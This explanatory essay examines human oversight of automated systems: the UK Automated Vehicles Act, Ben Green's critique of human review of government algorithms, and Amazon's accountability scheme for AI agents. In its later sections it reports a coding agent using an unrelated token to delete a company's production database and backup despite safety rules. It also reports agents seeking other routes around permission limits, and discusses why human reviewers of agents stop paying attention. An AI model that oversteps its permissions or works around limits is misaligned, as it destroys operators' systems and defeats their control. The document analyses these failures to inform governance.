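The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers England, Wales and Scotland. It follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a person to monitor it this way doesn't qualify, and its driver remains responsible as usual.

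To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, with the money and competence to keep the car up to standard while the authorisation lasts. Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. Giving regulators false safety information or withholding relevant information can be a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies. The Act places its main duty on a company, whereas Amazon's plan for software agents relies on a named person.

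The Act distinguishes between journeys with and without a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in the driving seat. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must remain fit to take over and still have other duties, including keeping the car insured. If there is no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi carrying only passengers, a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them, for instance when a car breaks down in traffic.

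When a car with a user-in-charge needs the person to drive, it must issue a "transition demand", a clear request to take control within a set period. The car must keep driving safely during that period and give the person enough time to prepare. If the person doesn't respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping. But the user's immunity ends when the period does, whether or not they have taken control.

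Compensation falls under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that a driver was careless or find a fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act ties this rule to its new authorisation system.

### The Tempe crash under British law

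The 2024 Act would not have protected Vasquez. Uber was testing an unfinished system and employed her to watch the road and intervene, so legally the car was not driving itself. She would have been an ordinary driver, and British prosecutors could have considered charging her with causing death by careless or dangerous driving. They could also have investigated Uber for corporate manslaughter, but would have had to prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part.

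If Uber had instead sold the same car to the public as self-driving, the car should have failed authorisation, because software that can't anticipate a person crossing between junctions is not as safe as a careful driver. If it had passed anyway, Vasquez would have been the user-in-charge. The alert 0.2 seconds before the impact gave her no time to prepare, so it could not have counted as a proper transition demand. She would have kept her immunity for the way the car drove, although she might still have faced a separate charge for using a phone.

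Under the 2024 Act, Uber, as the authorised entity, would have had to answer to the regulator. Investigators would have asked whether it had disclosed the one-second pause in braking and the software's trouble with jaywalkers. If it had hidden either, it could have faced prosecution. Herzberg's family would have claimed from the car's insurer. The insurer could have sought to reduce the payout because of how she crossed the road, and then sought to recover the money from Uber. In a robotaxi with no user-in-charge, there would have been no driver to blame, and a licensed operator would also have had to account for its oversight of the journey.

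The Act therefore removes the moral crumple zone for users of finished, authorised cars but leaves it largely intact for test drivers. This is partly unavoidable, because developers have to test unfinished software and someone has to be ready to stop the car. Regulators could still require the protections Uber adopted after the crash, such as a second employee and live monitoring of the driver's gaze.

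### When the Act takes effect, and the handover

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a permit scheme for small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026. On that timetable, the user's immunity and the authorised entity's duties are not yet in effect. The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but it covers only cars on an official list of self-driving vehicles, which was still empty when the 2024 Act passed.

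Much of the criticism concerns the handover from car to driver. In 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee warned that people who drive less will become less skilled, yet will be expected to take over in difficult conditions and at short notice. Bainbridge made the same point about control-room operators 40 years earlier.

Setting a takeover period that suits every driver is also hard. International rules for automated lane-keeping give the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts an emergency stop. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Some would have missed a ten-second deadline, and drivers with their hands back on the wheel may still not know what the traffic around them is doing.

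A user who misses the deadline for taking over becomes legally responsible for a car they aren't yet controlling. If the car has stopped in a fast lane and another vehicle hits it, prosecutors will have to decide whether the user ignored a fair warning or the company allowed too little time.

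## Rules for government algorithms and Ben Green's institutional oversight

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves responsibility from the person in the driving seat to a company. Rules on the algorithms that governments use often do the reverse by requiring an official to make or check the final decision. Courts, for instance, use such algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and welfare agencies use them to decide who qualifies for benefits.

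Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people can't provide the oversight these rules require. He also argues that the rules make it easier for agencies to adopt bad algorithms and avoid blame for the results. Under his alternative, institutional oversight, an agency would have to publicly justify an algorithm, and any human check on it, before adopting it.

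### What the 41 policies require

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world. They consist of 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the kind of human involvement they require.

Twenty of the laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision.

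Fourteen of the documents Green collected emphasise human discretion. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's ruling is likely to have a high impact. The developer of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants awaiting trial, stresses that judges need not follow it. All ten documents on American risk assessments are in this group, so its size partly reflects which documents Green chose to collect.

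Seven of the policies Green reviews require "meaningful" human involvement, including Washington State's rule for agencies that use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring conditions. The person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

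### Whether officials can perform the check

A ban on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest rule to evade, because an agency can have an official click "approve" on everything. It also misses most of the controversial cases, because a person already makes the final decision in them. The right to ask for human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and are able to wait. Few people appealed even when American insurers refused to pay for nursing-home care.

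Green argues that even when officials have real discretion, they use it badly. He draws on decades of research in which people followed wrong advice from software and rejected good advice. He reports most of these findings without figures. One exception comes from London, where police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. If 20 of every 100 matches were correct, for example, the officers would have accepted 60, including at least 40 of the 80 false ones. This evidence comes from police practice, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how well the same officers would have identified people without the software.

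In experiments with simulated bail or sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge could therefore sincerely try to use her own judgement and still be swayed, because the score changes what seems important. Green co-wrote one of these studies and several others that he relies on. He recommends testing officials as well as laypeople, since laypeople behave like experts only in some respects.

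In real courts, judges often depart from the algorithm, typically to detain someone it recommended releasing. Green counts this as evidence against judicial discretion. But a higher detention rate isn't an error in itself, since a judge may know something the score leaves out. His stronger evidence is that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

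"Meaningful" oversight works little better. Judges can already overrule an algorithm's recommendations, and explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations that are wrong. In one study that Green cites, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Some evidence suggests that people can catch algorithms' errors. Green himself cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial probably also found cancers that their software would have missed. Given these cases, Green's evidence doesn't prove that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports his proposal by showing that nobody should assume they can.

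### How a human check can excuse a bad algorithm

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human review makes a doubtful algorithm look safe to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing defendants. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court required a list of concerns to accompany the score and told judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

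Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the judge's discretion has to protect defendants from its errors. The court could reply that a score may influence a sentence without determining it, as a character reference does, but that assumes judges can limit a score's influence that way, and the experiments on simulated sentencing suggest they can't.

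Human review also lets an agency praise an algorithm while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When the public objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 24 matches for every one they accepted, so the department was relying almost entirely on them to catch errors. Green accepts that the officers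 should have investigated more thoroughly, but thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system. He compares the pattern to Elish's moral crumple zone.

He adds that even perfect review wouldn't make some systems acceptable. If officers caught every false match, facial recognition would still expand surveillance, and its reliability would make it harder to oppose. This objection is to the system's purpose, so testing the reviewers can't resolve it.

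### What an agency would have to prove

Institutional oversight has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses however accurate the algorithm is, and gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. For other uses, the agency must consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task it will perform, with stricter tests for higher-stakes decisions, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection.

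| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green doesn't want a person in every decision. He thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse when a trustworthy algorithm handles a decision that needs little discretion. According to KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues*, the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found, for example, that software was substantially better at detecting fake hotel reviews by itself than with a person in the loop.

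If people and an algorithm will make decisions together, the agency must test how well they do so. Researchers first study laypeople using the algorithm in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then study the officials who would use it in practice. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that people can check it as expected. The agency must also plan to monitor the results after adoption, for example by tracking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

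In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, a post on the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog, Columbia law professor Talia Gillis gives another reason to test the algorithm and its user together. She notes that most rules focus on the algorithm's accuracy and bias as if it decided alone, even where they require a person to decide. In a formal model she built with colleagues, removing a protected characteristic such as race from an algorithm could widen disparities in final decisions if the person using it was biased. An algorithm that seems fairer when tested alone may therefore lead to less fair decisions.

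In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments can use surveillance technology only if the city council approves it after discussion in a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and must explain how the final rule takes them into account.

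### A benefits-fraud score

Suppose a welfare agency pays 100,000 claimants, and 1% of the claims are fraudulent. A company offers software that would flag 2,000 claims a year, and an investigator would decide whether to stop each claimant's payments. Of the flagged claims, 400 would be fraudulent and 1,600 honest.

The agency first has to ask whether scoring claimants is acceptable at all. The answer may be no, as a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that a welfare surveillance system violated human rights. The agency then has to consider how much discretion the decision takes. Comparing declared income with tax records takes little, but deciding whether a mismatch is fraud takes a lot, because a claimant may have received back pay or missed a deadline because she was in hospital. So at best, the score could help people who make the decision themselves.

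Next the agency has to find out whether the score is accurate. Past investigations are a poor guide because staff chose whom to investigate, so any group they suspected more will appear to commit more fraud. The agency needs to investigate a random sample of claims and compare error rates between groups. If the company won't let the agency inspect its code and training data, the agency can't go ahead with the plan.

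The agency then tests the human check. After a trial with laypeople, it gives 60 investigators 40 old files that the software would have flagged, 8 fraudulent and 32 honest. Half the investigators see the score, and the others see the same files without it. Suppose the results, scaled up to 2,000 files a year, look like this:

| | Investigators see the score | Investigators don't see it |
|---|---|---|
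| Fraudulent claims stopped | 300 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Honest claims wrongly stopped | 800 of 1,600 | 160 of 1,600 |

Showing the score would stop 60 more frauds, but 640 more honest people would lose their payments. If the agency had required investigators to clear at least 90% of the honest claims, it would have to abandon its plan to show them the score. It should set that threshold before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever figure it got. Green doesn't specify a threshold, because what counts as an improvement depends on the decision.

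The agency could still use the software to choose which files investigators open, and hide the score from them. But if the random sample showed that the software found no more fraud than ordinary tip-offs do, or that the people it wrongly flagged were mainly from one ethnic group, the agency would have to drop the software too.

### Nine roles for a person in the loop

The experiment measures only whether investigators reach the right answer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers should first decide what the person is there to do. It warns of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who sees that software is consistent and people are flexible may add a person and expect both strengths. The result can just as easily combine their weaknesses, with the person slowing the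 software down but still having too little time to think.

They identify nine roles, several of which one person may fill. The table applies them to the fraud score.

| Role | What the investigator would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Spot a mistake, allow for unusual circumstances, or counter a bias |
| Resilience | Halt the system when a faulty data feed flags 10,000 people overnight |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
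| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person by hearing her account |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrong decision |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the agency has addressed concerns about the software |
| Friction | Slow down the decision to stop payments |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might otherwise take |
| Interface | Help the claimant deal with the system |

Green's tests directly measure the corrective role. His plan for continued monitoring also covers some of the resilience role, though a trial with 40 files can't show whether anyone could stop the system in an emergency. His plan shifts accountability from the investigator to the leaders who adopted the software, and it slows the agency down before adoption instead of at each decision, which moves the friction role earlier. He wants to eliminate the stand-in role, since his main complaint is about people whose presence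 only reassures the public.

Green's scheme protects the justificatory, dignitary and interface roles less well. It allows software to decide alone when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, so a claimant may have nobody to explain the decision or listen to her. Green considers discretion separately from accuracy because he cares about individual treatment, but a claimant may want a hearing even when the rules leave no room for judgement.

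The agency could test these roles too, for example by asking claimants whether they understood the reasons for a decision. An investigator who is poor at catching the software's errors might still be worth employing to phone people before their payments stop, but the agency couldn't describe those calls as a check on the software.

### Cost, delay and public approval

The random sample would be expensive. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, investigating 3,000 would uncover about 30 frauds, barely enough to judge the software's accuracy. At two hours per claim, the work would occupy more than three full-time investigators for a year and subject about 2,970 honest people to an investigation. This would be affordable for a large agency but not for a small town. Agencies could share their results, although Green notes that officials' responses to an algorithm depend on local details. A substantial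 software update might also require new tests.

Delay can harm people as well. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants do. If investigators currently rely on anonymous tips and wrongly stop 1,000 honest claims a year, about 80 people lose their payments during each month spent reviewing a better method. The experiments Green proposes would measure the current method for comparison, but only the new one has to pass before the agency can use it. He replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its practice in other ways.

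The public review is the weakest part of the proposal. Green concedes that robust participation "remains an open challenge". He describes how the Cambridge council reviews surveillance technology but gives no evidence that such councils reject weak proposals. Benefit claimants are a minority, and often an unpopular one, so a council could read that 800 honest people would lose their payments and still approve the score because its voters care more about fraud. The software company can pay experts to comment, while a claimant who works shifts may never hear that the agency has asked for comments. Publishing the code may also teach fraudsters how to avoid being flagged.

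Public approval could still improve on the present system, in which an agency can often adopt an algorithm without asking anyone. Journalists and opposition politicians can use a published error rate even if the council ignores it.

### The claimant whose payments stop

Suppose the council approves the version that hides the score, and investigators clear 90% of the honest claims. Each year 160 honest people still lose their payments. Green's scheme would warn the public of roughly that number, but neither stage gets anyone's money back. To recover it, a claimant needs notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a quick appeal, and preferably payments that continue until the appeal is over. Green rightly objects to treating appeals as a substitute for a sound algorithm, but claimants still need them when the algorithm is sound.

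He would judge the investigator by whether anyone could reasonably have expected her to catch the error. If she ignored a hospital letter in the file, she is at fault. If the file gave no sign of a mistake, the agency's leaders should answer for it. But they could then excuse themselves by pointing to a council vote in their favour and a report showing a 90% success rate, much as they can point to a reviewer's signature now. The council could guard against this by requiring the agency to set aside money for the 160 people it expects to harm.

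### When the AI system writes the analysis

Green wrote mainly about algorithms that produce a score or a match. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost any task a user can describe. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of such AI is "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks police want it to do. Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

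They argue that with a narrow tool, the person and the software do different jobs. An officer receives a reoffending score with a known error rate and adds what she knows about the case. But a general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the officer's own job. She can't notice that the summary leaves out a threat in a witness statement unless she reads the statement, so to check the summary she has to read the whole file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The model can also write a persuasive explanation of its reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer.

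There is a trade-off between saving time and reviewing carefully, but "incoherent" is too strong a word for it. Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to read a file and 30 to write the summary. If software writes the summary, she can read the file and spend 10 minutes comparing the two, which saves 20 minutes out of 90. That's worth having, but a police force that expected to save 80 minutes will do so only if officers skip reading the file. The trade-off is harshest for omissions, because links from the summary to the file would let her check a date in seconds but wouldn't lead her to facts the summary left out.

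Relins and Birks may also be too confident about human review of narrow tools. London's officers greatly overestimated the accuracy of facial recognition, which is a narrow tool, and doctors in the heart-sound trial followed another narrow system as it failed.

They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers can evaluate it for specific police tasks. Green's table leads to much the same result. If nobody can measure whether a summary is good enough, the police can't show that the software is trustworthy. Decisions about protecting a child also need a great deal of discretion, so people should then make them without the software. Limiting it to low-stakes paperwork doesn't easily solve the problem, because a supervisor may later rely on a routine summary when deciding whether to act on a safeguarding concern.

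### Relationships around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that human review is unreliable but argues that its quality depends more on relationships among people than on how one person interacts with one machine. Professionals develop much of their expertise by working with others, and software that sounds certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

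Banks also stresses professionals' relationships with developers and with the people their decisions affect. In the benefits agency, an investigator might learn about back pay by talking to the claimant. Investigators could discuss doubtful files together and tell the developer that back pay keeps triggering false flags. The developer could then fix the fault once, whereas an investigator working alone would have to catch it every time.

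Some of the earlier cases fit this account. The Swedish radiologists' consensus meetings let them share difficult examinations, while naviHealth's target discouraged case managers from arguing for their patients. But Banks's essay does not measure how much checks improve when relationships are better, and colleagues who use the same software may share its mistakes. Good relationships also don't solve the time problem in the policing paper, because someone still has to read the file.

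### Testing a reviewer's power to change the outcome

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer appears to have control but can't exercise independent judgement. They propose that organisations test "reviewing power" instead of counting completed reviews. Their measures include average time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers overrule the system or refer a case to someone senior. The paper is a perspective piece and reports no new data.

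Some of these measures are easy to misread. A long review time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while doing something else. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a 98% approval rate may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading its output. Some of the official guidance in Green's survey nevertheless treats constant agreement as a sign that the software is really making the decisions. An agency that followed this guidance too literally would push its staff to overturn decisions just to lower the agreement rate.

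Planted errors are more informative. The benefits agency could mix 100 invented, wrongly flagged files into a year's work. If investigators caught 70, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 60% and 78%. The agency would also need to plant correctly flagged files, because otherwise an investigator who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. For a police summary, testers could remove an important fact and check whether the officer noticed. The planted files have to look real, and no such test can cover a type of error that nobody has thought of.

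Catching an error also achieves little if the reviewer can't act on it. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If investigators reject 300 flags in a year and managers stop the payments anyway in 250 of those cases, the investigators have little power. They also recommend setting a failure threshold at which the organisation must withdraw the system. Under Green's scheme, a council could make that threshold binding by letting its approval of the system lapse when the catch rate fell below the figure in the agency's report.

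## Amazon's end-to-end accountability

Each AI agent inside Amazon acts on behalf of a named person, who answers for what it does even though nobody approves every step. Green's scheme instead holds an agency's leaders responsible for an algorithm because they chose to adopt it. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, described Amazon's approach in June 2026 and called it "accountability end to end". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* covers his argument and the accompanying controls.

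### Why repeated approval decays

Brandwine blames "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. His example is an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms she becomes less careful, and eventually she misses a real emergency. He expects the same to happen, and quickly, to people who approve an agent's actions.

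A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but one who has learned that nothing happens when she doesn't read the requests has no reason to start reading them again. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and she approves 50 a day unread, she has a 78% chance of getting through a five-day week without approving anything harmful, so in most weeks the shortcut will seem safe.

Brandwine argues from experience and analogy. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers supports his claim that reviewers get worse over time, but not that they start out well, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

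His argument also applies to the people who would supervise agents under his own scheme. Employees want powerful agents with broad access, while security teams want narrow permissions. An employee who gives an agent extra access to meet a deadline will probably do it again if they see no harm result.

### Identities, owners and limits

If an agent logs in with Eric's password and deletes a file, the company's records show that Eric deleted it. Amazon therefore gives every agent its own identity, and the log shows that the agent acted on Eric's behalf. According to The Next Web, the aim is for people to think about how they deploy agents without becoming afraid to use them.

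Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, sells tools for doing the same. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes one of them. When Eric logs in, he receives an access token, a digital pass that proves who he is. If his agent needs a sales database, it exchanges this pass for a narrower one that identifies both him and the agent and works only for that database. The database can then check what each is allowed to do. Previously, Eric would have had to consent separately for each protected resource. The new method improves the record, but it also removes a chance for him to refuse.

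AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* also tells customers to stop agents from taking on roles meant for people. Otherwise an agent could gain a person's permissions, and its actions would appear under that person's name.

The owner is the person who deployed the agent. If the agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, the owner is responsible, even if they never saw the script. To make such outages less likely, Amazon limits agents in three ways. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to upgrade the test copy of a shop's order database:

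| Limit | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | All agents | No agent may delete a production database |
| Maximum privilege | One agent | This agent may change order databases but never payroll |
| Task permission | One task | The agent may upgrade the test copy today |

An action goes ahead only if all three limits allow it. AWS advises customers to start an agent with no permissions, add only what each task needs, and set a ceiling on its permissions that still holds if someone later loosens the agent's own policy. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reports that Garman wrote in November 2026 that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

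Task permissions are probably the hardest to get right, because software has to generate them from what the user seems to want. When the Claude Code user wanted old branches cleaned up, the software could easily have granted permission to delete the shared copies.

Agents also look for ways around limits. Brandwine says that an agent asked to upgrade a database can fixate on deleting and recreating it. If Amazon tells the agent only that it lacks permission, it tries another way to do it. He says that agents do "dramatically" better when Amazon explains that the deletion would disrupt production and tells them not to cause disruption. An agent may still ignore that instruction, so the enforced limits matter more.

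In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning, or methods for proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI, says in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that Greenlight will stop "rogue and unpredictable behaviour". A proof can show that an action complies with a written rule, but someone still has to write the right rule and label the live database correctly.

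### What Google, Microsoft and IBM have said

The Next Web presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon, but their statements overlap less than that suggests.

Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said of cybersecurity in April 2026 that the industry had moved to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans". Google uses agents for routine security work because they operate at machine speed. That speed is a reason not to wait for a person, but it doesn't determine who is accountable when a defensive agent shuts down the wrong server.

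Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for "loop learning", in which a company builds its workflows and accumulated judgement into AI systems that improve with use. This is mainly advice about getting more value from AI. Microsoft also launched more capable agents under the name Autopilot in November. Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* describes Microsoft's approach as similar to Amazon's, though this is the reporter's own comparison.

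According to The Next Web, IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". IBM's own people sound less hostile to review. Francesca Rossi, who leads its work on responsible AI, told IBM's in-house publication that only a human can be accountable for what AI produces, and that she opens and checks every citation AI suggests for a paper. In CIOL's *Building Responsible AI at Scale*, an IBM interviewee said that humans are "always in the loop" for critical decisions, and that the designers of an agent and the companies deploying it each have defined duties. IBM agrees with Amazon that software can't be accountable, but it seems to want a human check wherever a mistake would matter most.

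Amazon's executives now say people should be "on the loop". Marc Brooker, a distinguished engineer at AWS, told Mint that this means managers decide what agents may do and which data they may use. This is closer to human-over-the-loop supervision than to monitoring, which is of little use if an agent can do serious damage in a few seconds.

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) retells the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match.

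The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation, including deletion, and the volume had the same name in the test and live systems. Crane had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. He said there was no confirmation step. The production database and its backup were gone in nine seconds, while he watched from his computer.

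Suppose the same thing happens at a larger company that follows Amazon's scheme. An engineer deploys an agent to repair a test system, and a separate platform team manages permissions. The combined logs might look like this:

| Time | Action | Recorded identity |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Start task: repair the test system | Engineer |
| 14:05:31 | Fail to log in to the test database | Agent 17, on behalf of the engineer |
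| 14:05:33 | Read a file from another project | Agent 17, on behalf of the engineer |
| 14:05:40 | Delete the volume "orders" | Platform team's token |

The last entry names the wrong party because the hosting company received a valid token and recorded its owner, so the record of the damaging action doesn't identify the agent. Investigators could work out what happened from the file the agent had read seven seconds earlier, but only if they had both companies' logs. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes the wider problem in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). She says AWS can identify and restrict agents on its own platform, but large companies run agents across several clouds and need to govern them together.

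Under Amazon's rule the engineer is responsible, because she deployed the agent. She should have to explain what happened and organise the repair. Whether she is at fault depends on how the token got into that file. If she copied it there for convenience, much of the blame is hers, but if the platform team left it there two years earlier, she may not have known it existed.

The platform team bears more responsibility. It created a token that could delete anything, let the agent read a file it didn't need, gave the test and live volumes the same name, and kept the backup where one command could destroy it with the original. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. The hosting company should also explain why it carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation.

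The model's developer is responsible for the agent disregarding its safety rules, since the engineer couldn't inspect or fix the model. The developer should know how often this happens and should have warned its customers. But the company can't pass all the blame to the developer. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data company Archive360, argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that a business is responsible for how it uses an agent, although the vendor may share responsibility for a defect.

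No reviewer approved the deletion. If a colleague had approved a plan to "repair the test system", she would be accountable for the plan but not for a deletion it didn't mention. If she had been shown a prompt to delete "orders", she couldn't have known which copy would be deleted. Approving the prompt would have been her mistake only if it had identified the live database. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware applies the same standard in ITPro, saying that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake".

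Naming a single owner helps in the first hour, when someone has to take charge, but it doesn't show who was at fault. Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, lists questions a company should be able to answer about an agent's actions, including who authorised the whole transaction, what the agent's configuration allowed, whether the agent did only that, and whether it lost its privileges afterwards. To answer these questions here, investigators would need a history of who changed each permission, which would lead them to the platform team.

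### Answering for 100,000 actions a day

Suppose the engineer owns 50 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day. To review all 100,000 actions in an eight-hour day, she would have to read about three and a half every second. At ten seconds per action, it would take 35 people to read them all.

If one action in 10,000 would do harm and the permission limits stop 90% of those, one harmful action still gets through each day, or about 250 a working year. Nobody will take the job if the company disciplines her for every one, but if she never faces any consequences, she will stop responding, as the nurse did with alarms.

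If she read a random sample of 200 actions each day, at a minute each, she would spend more than three hours and have a 0.2% chance of seeing any particular harmful action. A sample is better at revealing common faults. If her agents broke a company rule in 1% of their actions, she would find at least one example on 87% of days.

She would do better to concentrate on actions that nobody can undo. If there are 100 of these a day, she can spend two minutes on each before it takes effect. That would be human-in-the-loop review again, but for only a thousandth of the actions.

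She can't answer for the rest as if she had judged each action, but she can answer for the decisions that shaped them, such as why she needed 50 agents, what access she requested, which events trigger an alert, and how quickly she stopped an agent once something looked wrong. An investigator could establish whether she did these things well. The company should write them down as her duties beforehand, because after an outage almost any setting can look careless.

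Fifty agents may be too many even for that, since she has less than ten minutes a day for each. And if they all run on the same model and its developer updates it overnight, they may all start making the same mistake the next morning. A company that takes ownership seriously would therefore probably have to cap the number of agents one person can own.

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents in the previous year in which someone had to correct an AI agent, and about nine of these took more than four hours to contain. The count includes only incidents that the executives knew about, and 70% of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

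### Who benefits and who takes the blame

Amazon has a commercial reason to favour this scheme. AWS, which sold $46 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026 according to Observer, sells both AI agents and the controls for them. An agent that stops for approval at every step is worth less to customers. One AWS agent is a recruiter that conducts voice interviews "with no human in the loop", according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

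Brandwine was describing Amazon's own staff, but Amazon also gains if customers adopt his rule, because their employees will then answer for agents that Amazon built. His criticism of repeated approval is easier to trust because Green, who has no agents to sell, is just as sceptical of human review. Van der Hout advises customers who get their infrastructure, agents and security controls from one provider to find an independent way to test those controls.

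A more basic objection is that a log can identify an owner without giving her any control over the agent. In IBM's survey, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM benefits from that finding because it sells products for governing AI, but an ordinary engineer probably has less control than a chief technology officer. ITPro recommends that every important AI workflow have a named owner who can change or suspend it. Without that power, the owner is close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

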